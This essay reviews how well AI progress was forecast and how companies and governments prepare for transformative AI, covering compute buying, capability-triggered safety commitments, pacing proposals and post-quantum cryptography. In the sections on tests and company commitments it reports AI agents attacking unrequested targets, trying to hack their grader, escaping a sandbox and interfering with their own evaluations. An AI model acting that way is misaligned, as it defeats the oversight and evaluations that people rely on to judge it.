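| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is an expert's level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

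The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, though this is less impressive if the forecasters knew that OpenAI had announced a score of 24% for o3. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts were partly predictions about company policy.

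The same people did worse at predicting commercial and public reactions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure that was several months old, which explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold from the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

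Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts against 18 months of progress. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and included his own answers. The panel surveys 339 experts from companies, universities and government every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and also collects forecasts from superforecasters and the public. Almost all the forecasts that Todd examined were too low:

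| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
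| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were too low, even though he expected faster progress than most of the panel. He had not expected FrontierMath scores of 90% or more until 2030.

He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months.

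This ranking deserves some caution because it compares leaders' public statements with answers to a panel's questions, so the groups were not all forecasting the same things. It also covers a period of unusually fast progress, when people who always predict rapid progress do well whether or not they have special insight. Still, the gap between experts and superforecasters is consistent with the results of the 2022 tournament, which used different questions.

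Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. Todd cites Grace's December 2024 survey, in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or helping substantially, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

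The experts on the panel disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance of such a result by 2030 at 50% or more, while another quarter put it at 10% or less. Someone who saw only the median would not have known that many experts thought it could come soon.

### Why some questions are easier than others

Forecasters have done best at predicting AI scores on a named benchmark about a year ahead. They know the current score, how quickly it has been rising, and that it cannot pass 100%. Revenue has no such ceiling, and it depends on customers as well as on the models.

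An error about the speed of progress looks larger in a forecast of when something will happen. Suppose the best score on a test is 20%, and a forecaster expects it to rise by 10 points a year when it will really rise by 20. The forecast for next year is 30% and the result is 40%, an error of only 10 points. But the same forecaster would expect AI to take seven years to reach 90%, when it will really take three and a half. The same mistake does far more harm to a plan that depends on a date.

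Benchmark forecasts also go badly wrong when there is little trend to extend. The best score on MATH was 7% when Steinhardt's forecasters made their predictions, and the benchmark's creators had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. Todd adds that people misjudge low scores. He writes that, at a steady pace of improvement, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles at each step, it goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who sees the first step as a gain of two points, and expects the same gain each time, will predict 10% instead of 32%. Doubling can't continue near the top of the scale, but at low scores it makes progress look slower than it is.

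People's answers to long-range questions about the whole economy may also be inconsistent. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants about transformative AI, which they defined as a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. The superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% by 2070, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). But they gave only 3% for such growth by 2100. The probability by 2100 cannot be lower than the probability by 2070, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

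Good short-range forecasters can't settle the long-range question either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the tournament between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that the scores mean much for the economy.

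Questions about AI may also be harder than questions on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. The analysis compared the forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. He acknowledges that the AI questions may just have been harder. Metaculus itself examined 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical questions about AI and found that its forecasts clearly beat naive guesses on both types.

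### Whether forecasts are usually too slow

Forecasters underestimated AI's results on mathematics, language and revenue, but they have often overestimated progress in other parts of AI. Assuming that AI will arrive sooner than they say is therefore not a reliable correction. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, forecasters expected image-recognition models to improve more than they did at resisting pictures altered to fool them, according to a summary quoted in *Jacob Steinhardt*, an index of links from Alexander's blog. In the AI Digest survey, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high.

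Famous forecasts often predict faster progress than actually occurs. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the one about an olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five hand-picked predictions are a tiny sample, and bold claims with early dates attract attention because they are extreme. The median of a large panel excludes such extremes, which may partly explain why panel forecasts look too slow while famous ones look too fast.

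Most of the numerical forecasts in the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, were too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation and the speed-up of AI research were also behind schedule, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion.

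The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged their results. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category of predictions, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July 2026, more data had raised their main estimate to about 75%. Revenue was even further ahead of the scenario by September, when Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

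Todd thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 might have been too high, though not by enough to put the result outside his interval. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Forecasters do not seem to underestimate every new technology. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were both far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

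Since 2021, panels have mostly underestimated how quickly language models would improve at well-defined tasks and how much customers would pay for them. On robustness, public concern and the wider economy, they have been about right or have expected change too soon. Forecasters of transformative AI therefore shouldn't make all their predicted dates earlier by the same amount.

### What improves a forecast

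Among ways to improve forecasts, combining many people's answers has the best-measured benefit. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats five-sixths of the others. But a median cannot correct an error that nearly everyone shares, so it did not help with the olympiad.

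Adding forecasters to a team does not help if they are much worse than the existing members. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters at Metaculus. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, close to a tie. A team of all 274 programs scored 12 points below them.

Extending a trend is a good starting point. Even the combined forecasts in the 2022 tournament did not clearly beat a rule that only extended past trends. But it is hard to decide which trend to extend. Todd says his forecasts from early 2025 underestimated the pace of progress largely because he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He therefore often chose a number halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued.

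Using several trends protects a forecaster against one bad measure. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had relied on METR's time horizon to predict when AI would automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this method serviceable but very weak, because nobody knows what time horizon full automation requires. In August they added two other measures, revenue and the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. For the speed-up, they extrapolate the gain over normal speed. If engineers worked 1.5 times as fast, for example, the gain would be 0.5, and four doublings would raise it to 8, making them nine times as fast. Their forecast dates hardly changed, but they felt somewhat more confident. Agreement between measures is reassuring only if the measures can be wrong independently of each other, and nobody has yet scored how much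 using several trends improves forecasts of AI.

Forecasters very often make their intervals too narrow. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers to give 90% confidence intervals for 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Carlini (2025) found their intervals overconfident before any of the outcomes were known. For one question, readers estimated the share of human participants that AI would beat in a programming contest. So many gave narrow ranges in different places that no possible result could fall inside more than half of the ranges. He saw similar overconfidence throughout the survey, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who expected AI to fizzle out.

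Widening an interval makes it more likely to contain the answer but does not improve the central estimate. Steinhardt's contest gives a rough idea of the benefit, because Hypermind's software limited how wide some forecasts could be. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one participant guessed there was a 40% chance that their 90% interval would have contained the MMLU result without the limit. They thought the MATH result would very probably have fallen outside their interval anyway. An interval can also be too wide to help a planner, such as a range of 0 to 100%, which contains every possible benchmark score.

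Frequent updating helps when new evidence arrives, but it can also add noise. Alexander describes how Metaculus's median date for one version of general AI moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, then moved about 15 years later for no obvious reason. It became much earlier again in April 2022, when Google's PaLM model confirmed a trend many people already expected, but hardly changed in response to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

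The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts about once a quarter and gives its reasons, so readers can judge whether a change was justified. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought the time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to reach that point from three years of work to one.

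In November the group made a larger change, after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would rather have AIs do its research without humans than have the world's best human researchers do it without AI. The whole group now thinks this will probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. Nobody can tell whether these changes made the forecasts more accurate until the events happen or fail to happen. Steinhardt and Todd both did better after correcting earlier mistakes, but they are only two forecasters, and some forecasts get easier as the deadline approaches.

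Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as how likely unemployment is to pass 10% by 2030 if AI can do most office work by 2028. They can show whether two people disagree about the technology or about its effects. But most can never be scored, because their conditions are not met. If a forecaster answers 50 questions and each condition has a 20% chance of being met, about ten can be scored. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions as a remaining challenge for forecasting by AI, so there is little evidence yet of how much they help.

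Writing predictions down makes it possible to learn from them, though it does not make them more accurate. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who scored his own yearly forecasts, found those for 2017 much easier to judge than those for 2016 because he had put most of them in one blog post and made them fairly objective. But he had still predicted "impressive" progress on one subject without saying what would count, and had left out details needed to judge his numerical forecasts about Atari games.

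AI may make all of these methods cheaper. Alexander writes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and can do in moments work that would take a team of superforecasters weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Wilson's results are slightly less favourable to AI, since four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. But the best programs trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and had almost caught up by the summer of 2026. Most ordinary questions concern events a few months away, so these scores do not yet show that AI can predict the arrival of transformative AI.

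## Preparing for an event that is expected but has no date

Companies and governments have to decide when to start preparing for transformative AI even though nobody can reliably say when it will arrive. They can decide without an exact date, but they need to know roughly how likely it is to arrive each year, how long preparation takes, and how much warning they will get.

### Warning time and preparation time

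Preparation that takes longer than the warning lasts must begin before anyone knows the date. A data centre takes a year or two to build, while the first signs of a new ability may appear a year or less before the ability itself. A company that waits for those signs will often get its data centre too late.

Suppose a government believes there is a 20% chance each year that AI will become capable of some new kind of attack, and the defences take two years to build. The chance that two years pass without the attack becoming possible is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so if the government starts today, there is a 36% chance that the defences will be finished too late. If it waits a year, that chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³).

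The year's delay therefore adds about 13 percentage points to the chance that the government is unprepared. If being unprepared would cost $10 billion, the delay costs $1.3 billion on average. Waiting makes sense only if it saves more than that, for instance because next year's defences will be much cheaper. If being unprepared would cost only $100 million, the average cost of the delay falls to $13 million, and waiting may well be sensible.

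Two officials can disagree by a factor of three about how likely the event is in a given year and still agree to start preparing now. If $10 billion is at stake, waiting costs about $0.8 billion on average when the annual chance is 10%, and about $1.5 billion when it is 30%.

A government can start preparing early without paying for everything early. Suppose the first 18 months of preparation go to design, permits and training, and the last six months to expensive equipment. If the government can count on six months' warning, it can do the first part now and buy the equipment when the warning comes. It will then be ready for any arrival more than two years away, and it won't have bought equipment for an event that never happens.

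### How much compute to buy

Compute is hard to divide up like this, because a company has to pay for most of it long before customers use it. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel he had a hunch that powerful AI would arrive in one to three years. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic was not buying as many chips as it could. Amodei answered that he was fairly confident about the technology but much less confident about how soon revenue would follow.

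Anthropic had begun 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, after growing tenfold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. To be ready, Anthropic would have to order compute a year in advance, and Amodei put the commitment at $5 trillion, or $1 trillion a year for five years. He said that if revenue then reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of one year's compute bill. The company would also go bankrupt if it bought compute on the expectation that powerful AI would arrive in mid-2027 and it arrived in mid-2028.

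Larger companies can survive a bigger mistake because they have other profitable businesses that could cover a loss on AI. Fortune compares Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American infrastructure with the capital spending that others planned for 2026 alone: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta.

Amodei's problem resembles one that economists call the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers each morning before knowing how many people will want one. Let u be the cost of being one unit short, and o the cost of one unit that goes unused. F is the probability that demand turns out to be no higher than the amount the company has already decided to buy. One more unit saves u with probability 1 − F and wastes o with probability F, so the company should keep buying until

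(1 − F) × u = F × o

which gives

F = u / (u + o)

If an unused unit costs three times as much as a missing one (u = 1 and o = 3), F is 0.25. The company should then buy enough to meet the 25th percentile of its demand forecast, the level that demand has a 25% chance of falling below.

In an invented example, a company thinks its revenue in two years could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, with the same chance of falling in any two ranges whose ends differ by the same factor ($100–200 billion and $400–800 billion, say). Its median forecast is then $316 billion. How much compute it should buy depends heavily on the two costs:

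| Cost of a unit short : cost of a unit unused | Percentile of demand | Revenue the company should be able to serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 10th | $126 billion |
| 1 : 3 | 25th | $178 billion |
| 1 : 1 | 50th | $316 billion |
| 3 : 1 | 75th | $562 billion |

A company that buys enough compute for the 25th percentile of its demand forecast will run short three times out of four, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Anthropic's compute shortage in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that it planned badly. Amodei had said in February that he accepted some risk of failing to meet demand, and that Anthropic's purchases would not cover another full year of tenfold growth.

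The formula assumes that every unused unit costs the same. But a surplus large enough to bankrupt the company is much worse than a small one, which is a reason to buy less. Surplus chips also aren't wasted, because the company can use them for research. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half to train new models. Customers bring in $150 billion, which leaves a profit of $50 billion after paying for all the compute. If demand is lower than expected, the company has more compute for research but may lose money, while higher demand increases profit and leaves less compute for research.

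Patel objected that a country of geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars, and that if existing companies were slow to use it, the geniuses could start their own. He argued that even on the longest timeline Amodei had given, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Its actual plans looked to him more like those of a company that expected to wait ten years for trillions in revenue.

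Amodei replied that the whole industry was building perhaps 10–15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that this was growing about threefold a year, which would bring it to around 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $1–1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3–4.5 trillion in 2029. He added that he found it hard to see how the industry's revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

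This answers Patel's objection for the industry but not for Anthropic. Patel guessed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, and Amodei said only that such numbers were too small. But the objection assumes that a company buys for the future it thinks most likely. If running out of money is much worse than running out of chips, a company that sincerely expects powerful AI in two years will buy as if it were further away. Patel's better point was that a company might fall badly behind a rival that bought more. That risk raises u, which in the table would justify buying about three times as much.

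### Commitments triggered by what models can do

Safety measures also take time to build, but a company can tie them to a measured ability instead of a date, so the commitment applies whenever that ability arrives. It might promise not to release a model that can substantially help someone make a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place.

The company needs warning before the model reaches the threshold, so it sets an alarm at a lower level and tests regularly. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, called for tests at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). It aimed for a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute between the alarm and the dangerous level.

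Such a margin can be adequate when the company chooses it but become too small if models start to improve faster. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold increase takes about nine months. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level just after a test, and the company finds out three months later, with about six months left to finish its safeguards. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, the whole margin lasts less than five months, and the company may have less than two months left after the test.

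Companies may also learn late that a model has crossed a threshold because the evidence is ambiguous. For example, METR judged it merely plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

Tests can miss a dangerous ability. A model may do far better with different software around it, or the tests may be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. Models can also interfere with their own assessment, and a company can't rely on a score that the model may have altered. In his September essay, Amodei describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack into the program that was grading them.

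### How the companies' commitments changed in 2026

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In September it made a different kind of commitment, to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, reports that these evaluators have started work.

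Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, although it had not promised to and no incident had prompted it. It said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

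OpenAI's most visible change followed an accident. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. It then introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. Under a threshold policy, a model can go ahead unless a test finds a danger, so a weak test lets it through. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which should find it harder to show that a model is safe if its tests are weak.

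Anthropic now relies less on a promise to stop at a set level of ability and more on outside scrutiny and on delays whose length it chooses. The change gives the company more freedom to respond to something nobody foresaw, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether it has broken a promise.

### The proposals of November 30, 2026

Both companies' leaders proposed rules for the whole industry on the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what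 models do.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". This has an advantage over testing for abilities, which requires a model that already exists. Developers can predict a model's loss fairly accurately before they train it, so a company could see that a planned model would pass the limit and decide not to train it.

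But Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to any that didn't. They argue that companies must share the same rules because careful ones would otherwise fall behind, and say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Amodei proposed a speed limit instead of a ceiling. He is most concerned about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement or understanding. AI can't do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon. Companies already use AI for ordinary parts of AI research, such as writing code to filter training data, so a complete ban would be impractical.

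Amodei therefore wants the law to impose a waiting period after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the abilities of future frontier models. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, with a government agency able to extend it substantially. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment and may lengthen the period later.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic loses control of its models six generations after self-improvement takes off, fourteen days for each generation adds up to 84 days, less than three months. Häggström considers even six generations optimistic, and thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

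By the same calculation, the wait of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's legal proposal would add 12 to 18 months, while Anthropic's own wait would add about three months. In September Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety research, and his proposal would provide roughly that much. Both delays would probably be shorter in practice, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait.

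Amodei argues that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. That argument doesn't explain why 14 days is the right length. The Straits Times attributes the gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it does to pressure from investors and competitors. If so, the gap supports the case for a law, because it suggests that even a worried company will do little on its own.

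### What a limit on loss would miss

On December 4, Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's proposal and published Anthropic's own record of pretraining loss, but he gave three reasons why loss is a poor basis for a limit.

A limit on loss would not restrict the gains that come from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index:

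| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Companies could also cheat. Kaplan thinks they could change their training to make the loss look worse while keeping the model just as capable, with almost no downside. Outsiders would struggle to notice because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

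His other concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models unintended aims. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to make AI safer could therefore make models riskier at a given level of ability.

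Ivanov estimates that even if nobody cheated, a limit that held loss fixed would at most halve the speed of progress, assuming models at the leading companies behave like those anyone can download. He is not sure that they do, especially once a limit had made reinforcement learning the main way to improve them.

Halving the speed would still help people who need time to prepare, because a safety margin that lasts five months would last ten. Loss is probably a better measure than compute, the measure some laws use. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A rule that applied only above that number would not cover those models.

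Kaplan would still track loss but add three measures: a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors in the companies to check the figures. Several measures are harder to cheat than one, but when the measures disagree, a company could point to whichever is still below its limit.

### Governments and the evidence dilemma

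Governments have less information than the companies and usually take longer to act. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written by experts from many countries, calls their problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act before the evidence is strong, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait, a sudden jump in AI ability may leave society unprepared or make some harms impossible to prevent.

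More research does not remove the dilemma, because some of the evidence appears only when the ability does. For instance, a government that had waited for a clear trend in FrontierMath scores would have seen none until o3 scored far above earlier models.

Governments can ease the dilemma by doing the slow parts early. Passing a law and setting up an agency may take years, but an existing agency can change a number quickly. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, the agency could lengthen the wait without a new law. Governments can also adopt early rules that give evaluators access to AI companies. These rules impose a fairly small burden if the danger never comes, and they provide the evidence on which a government could base stricter measures.

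Amodei's outline for a law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. The first three mainly produce evidence, and the last two restrict what companies may do. A government unsure of the danger could adopt the first three now and write the last two to take effect only when an agency found certain signs. Lotz reports that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas. Some states could then act on weaker evidence than the whole country would accept, though companies would face rules that vary from state to state.

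No country can set the pace alone. Amodei writes that the White House has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is another preparation that takes time, because two governments that distrust each other would struggle to set up a hotline during an emergency.

### How cryptographers prepared early

Cryptography is a recent example of preparing for an event with no date. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, but nobody knew when anyone would build one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nevertheless began looking for replacements in 2016, and in August 2024 it published its first three finished standards, which rely on different mathematics.

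Michele Mosca, a mathematician who works on quantum computing, has a simple rule for when to start such a change. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to switch, and z the number of years until someone can break the old system. There is a problem if

x + y > z

If medical records must stay private for ten years and a hospital needs five years to switch to quantum-resistant encryption, it should start 15 years before quantum computers can break its current encryption. The ten years count because an attacker can copy encrypted messages today and read them later. The US National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are already collecting such messages and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*).

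The threat that emerged in 2026 came from AI. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They do not immediately threaten the public or affect NIST's new standards.

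The two companies had told the US government before they told the public. On December 2 the National Security Agency called on operators of national security systems to switch faster, ahead of a January 1 deadline it had already set. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish their own switch several years from now, but brought it forward to the first half of 2027.

They could do this because the slowest work, eight years of choosing and checking the new standards, was already complete. If NIST had waited until somebody found a weakness, the companies would have had nothing to switch to. The preparation also helped against a cause its planners had not had in mind, because they had planned for the loss of the old cryptography, and it mattered little whether a quantum computer or an AI model broke it.

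This was partly luck, because the new weaknesses could also have been in the mathematics behind the new standards, and future models may yet find some there. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes agility, the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly, as a better measure of readiness than faith in any particular algorithm. More than two years after NIST published its standards, two of the world's most technically skilled companies still had not finished switching to them.

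Preparing for transformative AI is harder. Cryptographers knew which systems would fail and could write replacements in advance. Nobody can specify a replacement for a job market or a system of government in the same way, so only some parts of preparing for AI resemble the cryptographers' task.

### The case against acting early

Early preparation can be wasted if people don't yet know enough to do it well. When people proposed pausing AI in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying the dangers of powerful AI with them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, he thought that the models had become an excellent source of evidence and that extra time had become far more valuable.

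This is a good reason to delay some kinds of research, but a weaker reason to delay preparations that don't depend on the details of future models. Better computer security, for example, would have been just as useful in 2023. Slowing down AI development could also harm patients, not only companies' finances. If AI will help to cure diseases, people who would have been cured may die during a delay. Amodei takes this seriously, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

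False alarms are another problem. Suppose one in 20 new models passes a dangerous threshold, and a test detects 90% of those models but also raises the alarm for 10% of the safe ones. Out of 200 models, ten are dangerous, and the test raises the alarm for nine of them and for 19 of the 190 safe models. Only nine of the 28 alarms, about a third, are real. Acting on every alarm is still worthwhile if a dangerous model would do more than about three times as much harm as a delay. But after several false alarms, people may start to ignore real ones too.

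OpenAI experienced this early on. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, because it feared people would misuse the model. It released that version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay itself did little harm, but critics could cite it whenever a company later called a model too dangerous to release.

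Some critics believe that such warnings mainly serve the companies that issue them. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) compares Altman's worry to a satirical headline, since he runs one of the companies responsible for the speed. A warning can advertise a product's power, and rules that large companies can easily afford may keep smaller rivals out. A shared limit would also let the leading companies slow down without being overtaken. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour.

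A company's motives are hard to establish, but its actions give some evidence of them. A warning is more credible if the company gives something up to support it. By that standard, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is better evidence of concern than its 14-day wait, and OpenAI's September pause is better evidence than its call for limits, which gave no numbers. Pachocki also accepted that publishing OpenAI's loss record would show competitors where the company stood.

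Outside checks are better still. In the cryptography case, the companies gave the details to the government, which could judge them before telling others to act. METR's access to Anthropic serves a similar purpose, although the company's redactions limit what the public can check. Governments could require such access from every leading company, so that they could judge whether a warning is justified without relying on the company's word.
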